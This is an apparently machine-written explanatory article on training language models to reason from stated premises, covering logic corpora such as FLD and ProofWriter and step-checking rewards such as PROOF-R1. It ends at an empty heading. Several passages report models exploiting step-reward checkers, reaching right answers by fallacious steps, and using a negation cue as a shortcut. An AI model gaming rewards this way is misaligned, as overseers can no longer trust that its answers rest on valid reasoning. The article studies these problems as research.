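# Training language models to reason from stated premises and to tell assumptions from verified facts

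## What it means to reason from premises

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. People use these models to answer questions about their own material, such as a contract, a set of house rules or a patient's notes. The answer has to follow from that material, even where the model learned something different in training. The person asking also needs to know how much the answer depends on things nobody has checked. A model can be good at reasoning from the material but bad at identifying what is unchecked, or the reverse. Logic and the philosophy of language supply the terms used to distinguish these two abilities.

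### Validity and truth

A premise is a statement, true or false, from which someone draws a conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true, and an argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion. A valid argument can therefore have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. The conclusion is false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were.

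An argument can also be invalid when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, every pope lives at the Vatican; John Paul II lives at the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because many people who live at the Vatican are not pope. The same form leads from the true premises that all basketballs are round and the Earth is round to the false conclusion that the Earth is a basketball. A sound argument is valid and has only true premises, so its conclusion is also true.

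Entailment is a demanding standard. If every swan observed so far has been white and Smoothy is a swan, then Smoothy is probably white, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* points out that Smoothy may still be black. Much sensible everyday reasoning is of this weaker, inductive kind, so a model that draws only entailed conclusions will sometimes decline to say what a reasonable person would confidently conclude.

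An argument can also be valid without anyone believing its premises. An assumption is a premise that someone accepts for the sake of argument, without committing to its truth. An assertion is a statement that someone puts forward as true, though it may be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished judging a thought to be true from merely entertaining it. Someone who says "if it is raining, umbrella sellers will be out" asserts the connection but does not assert that it is raining. A weather reporter can use the same words, "it is raining," to make an assertion, so the difference lies in how the speaker uses them.

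A verified fact is a statement that someone has checked against evidence outside the model, using a named procedure that can err. This definition is deliberately weaker than the ordinary meaning of "fact".

### One contract, four versions

From the premises "Contracts signed before 2020 need 30 days' notice" and "This contract was signed in 2018", it follows that this contract needs 30 days' notice. We can treat the rule as settled and change only how the date is introduced.

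| What the model has about the date | Status of the date | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose this one was signed in 2018." | Assumption | On that supposition, 30 days. The real notice period remains open. |
| "The manager says this one was signed in 2018." | Assertion | 30 days if the manager is right; nobody has checked the date yet. |
| The signed copy, which bears a 2018 date | Verified fact | 30 days, with the signed copy as evidence for the date. |
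| Nothing | Missing | The notice period does not follow from the rule alone; the signing date is needed. |

The step from date to notice period is the same in the first three versions, but they differ in what a reader may do with the result. A reader can use a supposed date to work out what would happen, but not to justify sending a termination letter. The manager's version needs an extra premise that is easy to miss, which is that the manager is right. Without it, "the manager says it was 2018" entails nothing about the notice period. Even the signed copy is fallible, because someone may have misread the date or a later agreement may have replaced the document, so a good answer names the copy as its source.

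When the signing date is missing, the right response is to abstain, which means saying that the question cannot be answered from what is given or known. It would be a mistake to answer 30 days because the rule mentions no other number. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the contract needs no notice. The rule covers only contracts from before 2020, so that conclusion would not follow even if the contract had been signed in 2021.

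Handling all four versions takes three abilities. A model has to derive what follows from the premises and notice when nothing does. It has to track the status of each premise, so that it does not start treating a supposition as a fact a few paragraphs later. It also has to check the facts, in this case by opening the file and reading the date. A model can easily have some of these abilities and lack others. For example, it might reason flawlessly but report the manager's date as settled, or find the right date in the archive and then misapply the rule.

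Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) draw part of this distinction in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They separate a model's awareness of the limits of its own knowledge from its ability to recognize whether the information provided is enough to answer a question. They define honesty in deduction as answering only when the premises entail the conclusion and abstaining otherwise. This definition covers derivation well but not status, since a model could meet it on every problem and still treat the 2018 date as a fact rather than a supposition.

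There is also evidence that training one ability can damage another. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, trained models on logic problems full of invented facts and found that using a method to prevent forgetting was critically important. They suggest that without it, the invented facts probably displace real ones the model had learned.

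### Why ordinary text does not separate the three

In pre-training, its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. The sentence "this one was signed in 2018" might occur there in a court judgment, a novel, an exam question or an email. In each case the model scores well by predicting what comes next in that document. Words such as "suppose" or "allegedly" often mark a statement as an assumption or an unverified claim, but often there is no such marker.

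In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) turn this into a philosophical argument. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. In pre-training, a model's internal states are good if they help to predict the text and bad if they do not, whether or not they are true. Even if the model forms an internal picture of the world, a false but simpler picture would serve its purpose if it predicted the text better. Hofweber and colleagues accept that truth probably does generally help prediction, but argue that it is then only a means to prediction. They add that later training can make truth a standard in its own right, for instance when human raters reward truthful answers.

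Next-token prediction can reward a model for tracking truth, under conditions that ordinary text meets only roughly. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), truth in natural text is mixed up with style, topic and frequency, so an apparent signal of truth inside a model may only track one of these. The study instead uses an artificial world in which each subject has one correct attribute and a small share of the statements are corrupted. True statements there tend to appear with other true ones, much as real speakers tend to be consistently reliable or unreliable, so a model can predict later statements better if it detects early whether a passage is truthful.

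Measurements on real models are less encouraging. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two openly published models saved at many points in pre-training. In one test, the prompt contained plainly true and false claims, each labeled, and the model then had to judge surprising claims, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which is true. A model that goes by what sounds true fails this test. Results swung back and forth between copies with no steady improvement, although scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

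The swings can be very large. In a related test, the answers to the example sums ran 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the next sum was not 4. The larger OLMo3 model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Another test reversed the labels on film reviews, so the model had to follow the examples even though they conflicted with what it had learned, which is close to reasoning from an unwelcome premise. There too, the models moved between following the examples and falling back on memory. Larger models did better but still had the problem. These results all come from models before any further training, so they don't describe the assistants that people use.

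Ordinary text is also poor training data for derivation. Morishita and colleagues argue that human writing contains few good samples of strict reasoning, and they point to the fallacies and biases of online debate.

One possible remedy is to change the text before training on it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting most sources as records of the form "someone claimed x", with the author and date. They reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, executed computations, proven results and hypotheses whose probability the model must estimate. The manager's remark would then appear in the training data as something the manager said. The idea is appealing, but so far they have specified what the conversion must achieve without giving an algorithm for it.

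### How further training works

Developers more often train the model further after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. The model still learns by next-token prediction, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but on carefully chosen examples. For the contract, someone would write many questions like the four above, each with a good answer. However, a model may learn the style of the examples without the principle behind them; Liu and colleagues note that the method tends to overfit to its demonstrations.

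In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question, a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to score answers, but nobody has to write example answers for the model to learn from. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the scores are called verifiable rewards. *PaperGym* (2026) describes training with verifiable rewards as the dominant way to train models to reason.

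Such models usually write a reasoning trace, the text of intermediate steps that comes before the answer. A well-known example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The model had to write its reasoning before its answer. It was rewarded for a correct final answer and for keeping to this format, but not for the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

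That result came from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the model learns nothing from a question on which every attempt scores the same.

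DeepSeek's correctness score was an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A step reward scores individual steps of the trace. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to game if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. Step rewards are more informative, but they usually come from another trained model, which can be biased and which the model in training can learn to exploit. An earlier study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found that outcome feedback is an efficient choice when only the final answer matters, and that feedback on the steps, or an approximation of it, is useful when the trace must also be right.

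In the contract example, a trace that reads "all our contracts need 30 days' notice, so 30 days" earns full marks from an outcome reward, although it rests on a premise nobody stated. "30 days" is also the notice period in three of the four versions. If the answer key holds only that number, training does not reward the model for distinguishing a supposition from the manager's word or the signed copy, however many problems it solves.

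### RuleTaker and ProofWriter

Work on training language models to reason from explicit premises took shape in 2020 at the Allen Institute for AI. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated small sets of facts and rules in simple English and trained a model, RuleTaker, to judge whether a further statement was true. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. The facts and rules changed from problem to problem, so memorizing them didn't help. The model reached 99% accuracy. A version trained on chains of at most three steps got 97.6% on chains of five, but one trained on at most two steps got 37.2%. Clark and colleagues claimed only that the model's answers matched those of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the model was "reasoning".

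RuleTaker had no "Unknown" answer. It used a closed-world assumption, which counts any statement that does not follow from the premises as false, so it would have treated a contract with no date as not needing 30 days' notice. In *ProofWriter*, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) added an open-world version with "Unknown" as a third answer. They also trained models to name a single missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. For the contract, that fact would be a signing date before 2020.

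ProofWriter's main advance was that it wrote out a proof along with its answer. On the original problems, 99.2% of its answers were correct, about the same as the 99.3% of an earlier system, PRover, but 96.2% of its proofs were correct, compared with 87.1% of PRover's. On problems that needed five steps, 99.3% of PRover's answers were correct but only 65.1% of its proofs were. A proof had to match a reference proof exactly to count as correct, but the gap is too wide for this strict marking to be the only explanation.

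Both systems learned from problems that used few words and rules. Morishita and colleagues count at most 100 hand-picked words and two deduction rules in RuleTaker's problems, compared with around 100,000 words and about 50 rules in their own 2024 collection. With so few words, a model may learn that a conclusion follows when the premises are about Bob and the colour green, without learning that the subject is irrelevant.

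## Writing training problems in which only the premises matter

In a good training problem, the answer depends only on the premises. A model gains nothing from stored knowledge of the subject (what it learned in training and can recall unprompted) or from noticing which words tend to accompany which answer. If a program generates the problems, it is fairly easy to make that knowledge useless. It is much harder to remove wording that hints at the answer, and researchers were still finding such hints in late 2026.

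### Building a problem by program

The usual method comes from Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*. Their generator, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), starts with a finished proof and turns it into a question. RuleTaker's generator instead wrote random facts and rules, then ran a logic program to find what followed from them, so its designers couldn't choose which inference rules a proof would use or control the proof's complexity.

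FLD picks a rule of inference at random and keeps attaching others to it. Suppose it starts with modus ponens, the rule that leads from E and "if E then F" to F. The next step might combine F with G to get "F and G". Another modus ponens, with "if F and G then H", then leads to H. This proof has three steps, and its premises are the four statements it uses without deriving them: E, G, "if E then F" and "if F and G then H". FLD can also extend the proof backward by adding a step that derives one of the premises.

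Next, the program adds distractors, statements that don't help to derive the answer. Some have the same logical form as a real premise, such as "if F and H then G". A later version also adds rules with one condition too many, such as "if E and J then F".

Finally, the program turns the formulas into sentences. For each formula it picks a template at random, such as "if A, then B" or "A leads to B", and it replaces the letters with random phrases. The finished problem might look like this:

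| Fact | Formula | Sentence | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If E and J, then F | If the lantern is retired and the Tuesday is woolen, then the harbor is folded. | Distractor |
| 2 | G | A senator melts. | Needed |
| 3 | If E, then F | The lantern being retired leads to the harbor being folded. | Needed |
| 4 | If F and H, then G | When the harbor is folded and the violin is taxable, a senator melts. | Distractor |
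| 5 | E | The lantern is retired. | Needed |
| 6 | If F and G, then H | The harbor being folded and a senator melting result in the violin being taxable. | Needed |

The model has to decide whether the violin is taxable and write out the steps. Facts 3 and 5 imply that the harbor is folded. Adding fact 2 gives "the harbor is folded and a senator melts", which with fact 6 implies that the violin is taxable, so the answer is "proved". Knowledge about violins or senators doesn't help. A model that cites fact 1 instead of fact 3 reaches the right answer by an invalid step, because it isn't given that the Tuesday is woolen.

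The same proof yields two more problems. The answer is "disproved" if the question is whether the violin is *not* taxable, and "unknown" if the program deletes fact 2. Fact 4 looks like another way to establish the claim about the senator, but it requires the violin to be taxable, which is what the problem asks.

We can check that the answer is unknown by imagining two situations in which the lantern is retired and the harbor is folded. In one, no senator melts and the violin isn't taxable; in the other, a senator melts and the violin is taxable. All five remaining facts hold in both, so they don't determine the answer. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, can find such situations. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) stores these situations with each undecided problem, so that a separate program can check the label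 without relying on the generator.

The model could also write its steps in logical symbols. However, *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared symbols and natural language as training data and found natural language particularly effective at conveying the core patterns of reasoning.

### Four design principles

In 2024, Morishita and colleagues extended their generator to produce a new collection, FLD×2, and argued for four features that such problems should have.

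The first is arbitrary content, which keeps a model from tying a rule to its subject, as it might if trained on RuleTaker's small vocabulary. People who saw a rule applied to only a few subjects would still guess the general rule, because they prefer simple rules. A learner without that preference could just as easily learn a rule that holds only for those subjects. To rule that out, the examples must cover all sorts of things, including things that don't exist.

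Training problems should also include cases where no conclusion follows. Suppose a model has seen many examples in which "F and G" and "if F and G then H" lead to H, and is then given only F and "if F and G then H". H does not follow, because nothing establishes G. In preliminary experiments, Morishita and colleagues often saw models answer H anyway, because the examples had never shown them when not to draw the conclusion. Someone would make the same mistake by reading "old contracts that nobody has amended need 30 days' notice" and applying it to an old contract without asking whether it had been amended.

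FLD×2 uses adversarial distractors, which closely resemble the statements that a proof needs. When a proof needs "F and G", the generator may add F alone. When it needs "if F then H", the generator may add "if F and G then H". A problem contains up to 20 distractors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, extend the near-miss approach. Their generator, ScaleLogic, offers four candidate conclusions and builds a complete proof for each. It then breaks three of the proofs, either by deleting one premise or by reversing a statement within it. Each wrong candidate is therefore one premise away from being right, and a model has little besides the proofs to help it find the right one.

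The third feature is a variety of rules and proof lengths. There are infinitely many valid rules of inference, so no collection can include them all. But the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid rule of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some") can be built from a small set of basic rules. For example, the rule that leads from "if F then G" and "if G then H" to "if F then H" needs no separate training, because one can suppose F, derive G and then H, and conclude "if F then H". In the 2023 study, models trained on the basic rules did better on other rules than models trained on a different selection. Long proofs remained difficult, so FLD×2 also includes common shortcuts, such as the step from "if F then G" to "if not G then not F".

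Finally, the wording should vary, or a model may learn to react only to "if" and "then". FLD×2 has dozens of ways to express each formula. But a new wording can change the meaning, which is a risk the other principles don't carry. Juran and colleagues found that FLD×2 uses "some" in most of its general rules, as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". The formula behind this sentence covers everything that is shadowed. The models they tested interpreted it as being about one particular thing, as most readers of English would.

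When they replaced "some" with "every" in 161 affected problems and left the logic unchanged, accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both gains are borderline statistically significant. Even so, a solver cannot catch this kind of fault because it checks only the formulas.

The collections differ widely on these features:

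| Collection | Vocabulary | Rules of inference | Steps | Distractors | Wordings per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker (2020) | Up to 100 words | 2 | 1–5 | Random | A few |
| FLD (2023) | About 15,000 words | 13 | 1–8 | Random, some shaped like real premises | 10–100 |
| FLD×2 (2024) | About 100,000 words | About 50 | 1–8 | Adversarial | 10–100, more varied than FLD |

### What the training achieved

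Morishita and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 100,000 problems from each collection. They then tested the models on 31 benchmarks, none of which came from the training collections. These are the average scores of the larger model, in percent:

| Benchmarks | Before | RuleTaker | FLD | FLD×2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
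| Mathematics | 60.0 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 46.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| All 31 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 64.4 |

The largest gains on single benchmarks were about 30 points in logic, 10 in code and 7 in mathematics. One error that training corrected illustrates the near miss. The premises were that Rhett was lazy and not modest, that Vivian was confused, and that anyone who is modest or not confused is not eager. Before training, the model concluded that Rhett was confused. Afterwards, it correctly answered that the premises don't determine whether he was.

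FLD alone produced most of the improvement. The larger vocabulary, extra rules and harder distractors of FLD×2 added only 0.2 points to the overall average, so the table supports the general recipe much better than the individual refinements.

To test the principles one at a time, the researchers also trained the smaller model on versions of FLD×2 that each lacked one feature. The full collection raised its logic average from 42.8 to 52.2. The average was 49.9 without distractors, 50.4 with only two rules of inference, and 51.5 with only single-step proofs. Neither cutting the vocabulary to 100 words nor using a single wording per formula changed the logic average. The smaller vocabulary still filled the formulas at random, so its result doesn't refute the argument for arbitrary content, but it suggests that 100 words may be enough.

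Morishita and colleagues call every principle indispensable because the average over all benchmarks fell each time they removed one. Much of that fall came from a group of commonsense and science tests, on which models trained on any of the five reduced collections scored about two points below those trained on the full one, FLD×2. But models trained on RuleTaker's problems, which are weaker on every principle, scored nearly as high on these tests as those trained on FLD×2, so something other than the missing principles probably explains the two-point gap.

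These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only about half of the FLD problems. In 2026, Juran and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, set to think only briefly, on FLD×2 problems that have a definite answer, and 90.5% of its readable answers were correct. It also made no mistakes on problems they had built to require up to 20 steps. But on those same problems, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 89% on proofs of one to three steps to 10% on proofs of 13 or more. Almost all of its errors were failures to find a proof, and in every case the researchers traced by hand, the premise it reported missing was in the text.

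Smaller recent models still benefit from such training. In *LogiNumSynth* (2025), fine-tuning on generated problems that combine logic and arithmetic raised the FOLIO score of Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model by 10.2 points. FOLIO's deduction problems use more natural English than most generated problems, so the gain reflects more than familiarity with templates.

### Preventing forgetting

Training on invented facts might damage a model's existing knowledge, so Morishita and colleagues took two precautions. They trained the model to produce only the proof steps and the answer, not the invented facts in the problem. They also used an algorithm called Recall Adam, which penalizes moving the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) too far from their values after pre-training. Recall Adam doesn't need the original training text, which developers often cannot get.

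The second precaution seems to have mattered a lot. Without it, training lowered the smaller model's average over all benchmarks from 47.9 to 43.5 and the larger model's from 60.0 to 58.8. With it, training raised the averages to 48.1 and 60.4. These comparisons used PARARULE-Plus, a larger collection related to RuleTaker's, with a vocabulary of at most 100 words. The researchers did not report results for training on FLD×2 without Recall Adam.

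Their explanation, that invented facts displaced real ones, doesn't fit the detailed results well. The unprotected smaller model lost only 0.4 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, but its mathematics average fell from 39.6 to 29.1. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, its score fell from 36.5 to 6.3 when it reasoned step by step without seeing examples first. The model apparently retained its factual knowledge but became much worse at working through problems in writing. Training on thousands of short, formulaic proofs may have damaged how it answered other questions.

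Another way to protect a model from forgetting is to keep ordinary text in the training data. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) continued training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on data that was 80% web text and instructions and 20% generated problems from logic, planning, mathematics and other fields. The model scored 41.7 on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, compared with 33.1 after the same training without generated problems. On MMLU subjects outside mathematics, formal logic and computer science, it scored 43.6 compared with 42.9, so there was no sign of forgetting. Two of the three other problem collections tested left the DROP score slightly lower than training without generated problems, so the choice of problems mattered. Mixing is simpler than Recall Adam, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

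### Shortcuts and faulty problems

A proof with five steps does not show that a problem needs five steps. For example, given the premises a, "if a then b", "if b then c" and so on up to "if e then f", a reasoner can prove f by applying modus ponens five times. But the reasoner can also merge "if a then b" and "if b then c" into "if a then c", and merge other pairs in the same way. Juran and colleagues count 42 different minimal proofs of f, and no step appears in all of them. In their audit, FLD×2 problems with a stated length of five had on average only about two steps that every proof had to include. For ProofWriter, RuleTaker's successor, the figure was 4.7.

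The researchers expected this to matter for training. A small model did learn more from problems in which nearly every step was necessary than from problems of the same stated length with few necessary steps, but most of the advantage came from the word "not". In the set with more necessary steps, statements that the premises contradicted were more likely to contain a negation, and the model had learned to use this pattern. Once the researchers had balanced negation across the answers, 14 repeated runs showed no clear difference between the two sets in how well the model told entailed statements from contradicted ones.

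ProofWriter has the same giveaway. In the test problems that Juran and colleagues used, 96% of the contradicted statements contained a negation, compared with 7% of the entailed ones. A rule that labels every statement with a negation "contradicted" and every other statement "entailed" scores 94.5%. Making the content arbitrary doesn't help, because the word "not" still predicts the answer. Problem writers therefore have to balance the wording across the answers, and then check whether the statement predicts the label without its premises.

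The mix of proof lengths matters more than the number of necessary steps. A model trained only on long proofs answered "unknown" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had an answer, though it was as accurate as any other model when it gave a definite answer. Adding short proofs prevented this. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning. Training was most efficient when the proofs grew longer gradually, and least efficient when all were long from the start.

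Wang and colleagues also measured how the number of training steps needed to reach 90% accuracy grows with D, the length of the longest chain in the proof. The number grew in proportion to D raised to a power, which was 1.05 when the problems used only "if … then" and 2.60 when they also used "and", "or", "not" and "all". Doubling D therefore roughly doubled the number of steps for the simplest logic and multiplied it by about six for the richest. The richer logic took more training but also brought larger gains on mathematics and science tests. Even the models trained on the longest proofs did no better than guessing when the test proofs were about three times as long as those in training.

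Varying the kind of problem also helps. Juran and colleagues combined ordinary deduction with modal logic, which deals with necessity and possibility, and with questions about what is true in a small, completely described world. They compared this mixture with an equal number of problems generated in the style of FLD×2, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained on the mixture did better on most tests. The 4-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 73% against 68% on FLD×2's own problems and 84% against 82% on FOLIO. These experiments used only 3,000 examples and trained the models to give the answer without any steps, so they provide little evidence about models that write out their reasoning.

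The mixture also taught the models to treat anything unstated as untrue, because some of its problems described a world completely. The models did this even when the text didn't justify it, and on FOLIO they began to call statements contradicted when the premises left them open. The researchers fixed this by hiding some of the facts and labeling the affected questions as undecided. But in every mixture they tried, the models kept answering "entailed" after the removal of a premise that every proof needed. This is the near miss again, and it is why training a model to abstain needs its own methods.

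Generated problems can also be wrong. Sileo and colleagues audited two widely used collections and confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine of SynLogic's generators. One scoring program gave full marks to any answer that wasn't blank, and one puzzle generator could display conditions that contradicted its stored solution. They had found subtler faults in their own collection during development, such as places where Python's rules of arithmetic differed from ordinary mathematical notation.

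In *PuzzleClone*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a check that would catch some of these mistakes. They turn 86 existing puzzles into templates and generate about 84,000 variants, with programs to compute the answers. Before they accept a template, they use it to reproduce the original puzzle and compare the computed answer with the known one. A match shows that the template gets one case right, though other variants could still contain errors.

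### Logic before language

All the training described so far came after a model had learned ordinary language, but problems can also be mixed into pre-training. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) did this in an earlier paper, also titled *Reasoning Core*, and got the best results when generated problems made up about a third of the text. The models became better at predicting correct answers on reasoning tests and slightly better at predicting ordinary text. However, they had fewer than 100 million parameters, far fewer than the models people use, and it's unclear whether the same proportion would suit a larger model.

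In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) began by collecting 247 rule schemata, which are general patterns of inference such as modus ponens. Of these, 49 come from the logic of whole statements, 77 from the traditional logic of syllogisms and 121 from first-order logic. A program picks a conclusion and works backward. It replaces the conclusion with premises from which a rule would derive it, then does the same with some of those premises. It also copies each proof with different symbols so that the model can't rely on particular letters.

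The model starts with random parameters and trains only on these symbolic proofs, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. It is given the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach, and it learns to write the next step. The researchers then replace the parts of the model tied to the logical symbols with untrained parts for English and keep the rest. The model then trains in the usual way on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

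The finished model has 254 million parameters. On 17 simple tasks it averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web text. A model that started on artificial bracket languages scored 80.3%, and one that started on procedures such as sorting scored 76.8%. The model that started on logic also reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English. Compressing it by removing 40% of its weights reduced its accuracy by 14.4% in relative terms, compared with 24.7% for the model trained only on web text.

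The 17 tasks mainly measured language skills, such as manipulating letter strings, forming words and understanding short passages. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the models that began with symbols had reached 80%, which may favor those models. The full-length results come from a single run of each kind of model. They did not test whether the model was better at deduction in English, or whether the advantage would last through fine-tuning. Starting with logic seems to help a small model learn language, but there is no evidence yet that it makes the model better at reasoning from stated premises.

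## Rewarding valid steps as well as right answers

An outcome reward treats every route to the right answer alike, including bad arguments. Suppose a problem gives a model four premises:

1. Contracts from before 2020 need 30 days' notice.
2. This contract is not from before 2020.
3. Trial contracts do not need 30 days' notice.
4. This contract is a trial contract.

Premises 3 and 4 show that this contract does not need 30 days' notice. But a model might reach the same answer by writing: "Contracts from before 2020 need 30 days' notice. This contract is not from before 2020. So it does not need 30 days' notice." This is denying the antecedent, the fallacy of inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". Premise 1 leaves open what newer contracts need. Because the answer is right, it earns full marks, and training makes the whole trace more likely, including the fallacy. On a problem without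 premise 4, the same habit would produce "no" where the right answer is "unknown".

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 logic puzzles, rewarding it for right answers and for following a strict output format. The model began to reflect on its work and verify it, and its new skills carried over to problems from the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions.

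In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with an outcome reward on ProverQA, a collection of generated problems in first-order logic. Its accuracy on the hard problems rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of attempts with both a right answer and valid reasoning rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. After training, about three quarters of the right answers therefore came with a flawed argument. The validity figures are rough because gpt-oss-120b, which judged the reasoning, often fails to find long proofs itself, although judging a proof is easier than finding one.

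### Checking a step with a solver

A program can check a step only if the step specifies what it is supposed to follow from. The model therefore has to write each step as a record that lists the premises or earlier steps it uses, the rule of inference, and the conclusion as a logical formula.

The program checks a step by contradiction. It runs a solver to find out whether the cited premises and the negation of the conclusion can all be true together. If they can't, the premises entail the conclusion. Otherwise, the solver has found a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the step is invalid.

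The check below covers two steps about the contract. B stands for "this contract is from before 2020", T for "it is a trial contract" and N for "it needs 30 days' notice".

| | Step from premises 3 and 4 | Step from premises 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cited premises | If T then not N; T | If B then N; not B |
| Conclusion | Not N | Not N |
| Negated conclusion | N | N |
| Can all three be true together? | No. The premises force "not N", which contradicts N. | Yes, if the contract is newer and needs 30 days' notice anyway. |
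| Verdict | Accepted | Rejected |

The solver must be given only the cited premises. With all four, it would accept the second step too, because "not N" follows from the four together. Testing a conclusion against every premise shows whether it follows from the problem, but not whether the premises the model cited support it.

### How PROOF-R1 assigns credit

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PROOF-R1, a training method built around this check. The model receives each premise as both a sentence and a formula, along with formal versions of the possible answers. It reasons freely, then writes its list of steps. The last step must match the answer the model selects.

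A program checks the steps in order, applying four tests to each. The step must be well formed, the statements it cites must entail its conclusion, and it must correctly use the rule it names. It must also make progress, which rules out repeating an earlier conclusion, restating a cited premise or concluding a tautology (a statement that is true whatever the premises are).

Conclusions that pass the entailment test join a list of trusted facts. Later steps may rely only on this list and the original premises. A second, stricter list contains the conclusions that also passed the rule test, and later rule tests use that list.

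One published example shows why this matters. Jayceon has no raw talent. He either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both. If he is dedicated, he either achieves success or stays humble, but not both. He achieves success. Does he stay humble?

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B concluded from the first two premises that Jayceon is not dedicated. The solver rejected this, since those premises entail the opposite. The model then used that conclusion to argue that he stays humble, and this step also failed because the conclusion wasn't on the trusted list. After training, the model derived that Jayceon is dedicated and then, from his dedication and success, that he does not stay humble. Both steps passed, and the answer was right.

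Each step receives one of four scores:

| Score | What the step achieved |
|---|---|
| 0 | It was malformed. |
| 0.1 | It was well formed, but its conclusion did not follow from trusted facts that it cited. |
| 0.3 | Its conclusion followed, but it did not fit the named rule or made no progress. |
| 1 | It passed all four tests. |

Some rules are harder to apply than others, so PROOF-R1 subtracts from each step's score a running average of recent scores for the same rule. Success with a hard rule therefore counts for more. PROOF-R1 keeps this average between 0.3 and 0.7, so a valid step that makes no progress cannot earn positive step credit.

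PROOF-R1 still rewards right answers, but it gives that reward only to the steps that support the answer. The program finds these steps by tracing citations back from the final step to the original premises. Steps outside this chain keep only their own step credit.

Suppose four of eight attempts reach the right answer, which gives each of the four an outcome credit of +1, and the running average for the named rule is 0.6. The fallacious step about the contract scores 0.1, which is 0.5 below average. Step credit has three times the weight of outcome credit, so the total is 3 × (−0.5) + 1 = −0.5, and training makes the step less likely even though the answer was right. The valid step from premises 3 and 4 gets 3 × 0.4 + 1 = 2.2. An outcome reward alone would give both steps +1.

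The fallacious step can instead end up with positive credit when right answers are rare. If only one attempt in eight is right, its outcome credit rises to about 2.6, and the fallacious step's total is about +1.1. This calculation omits some adjustments that Zhang and colleagues make to the credits, but it suggests that, on hard problems, training could still reward a bad argument that reaches the right answer by luck.

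If every step behind the answer passes the entailment test, the premises entail the answer, because each conclusion follows from statements the premises already entail. Zhang and colleagues prove this, provided the formulas match the sentences and the premises don't contradict one another. The proof establishes only validity, so the steps pass even if the manager's word is the only evidence that this is a trial contract.

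The credit also applies only to the listed steps. Nothing checks the free reasoning before them, so the model learns to write a valid proof but may have reached the answer another way.

### What PROOF-R1 achieved

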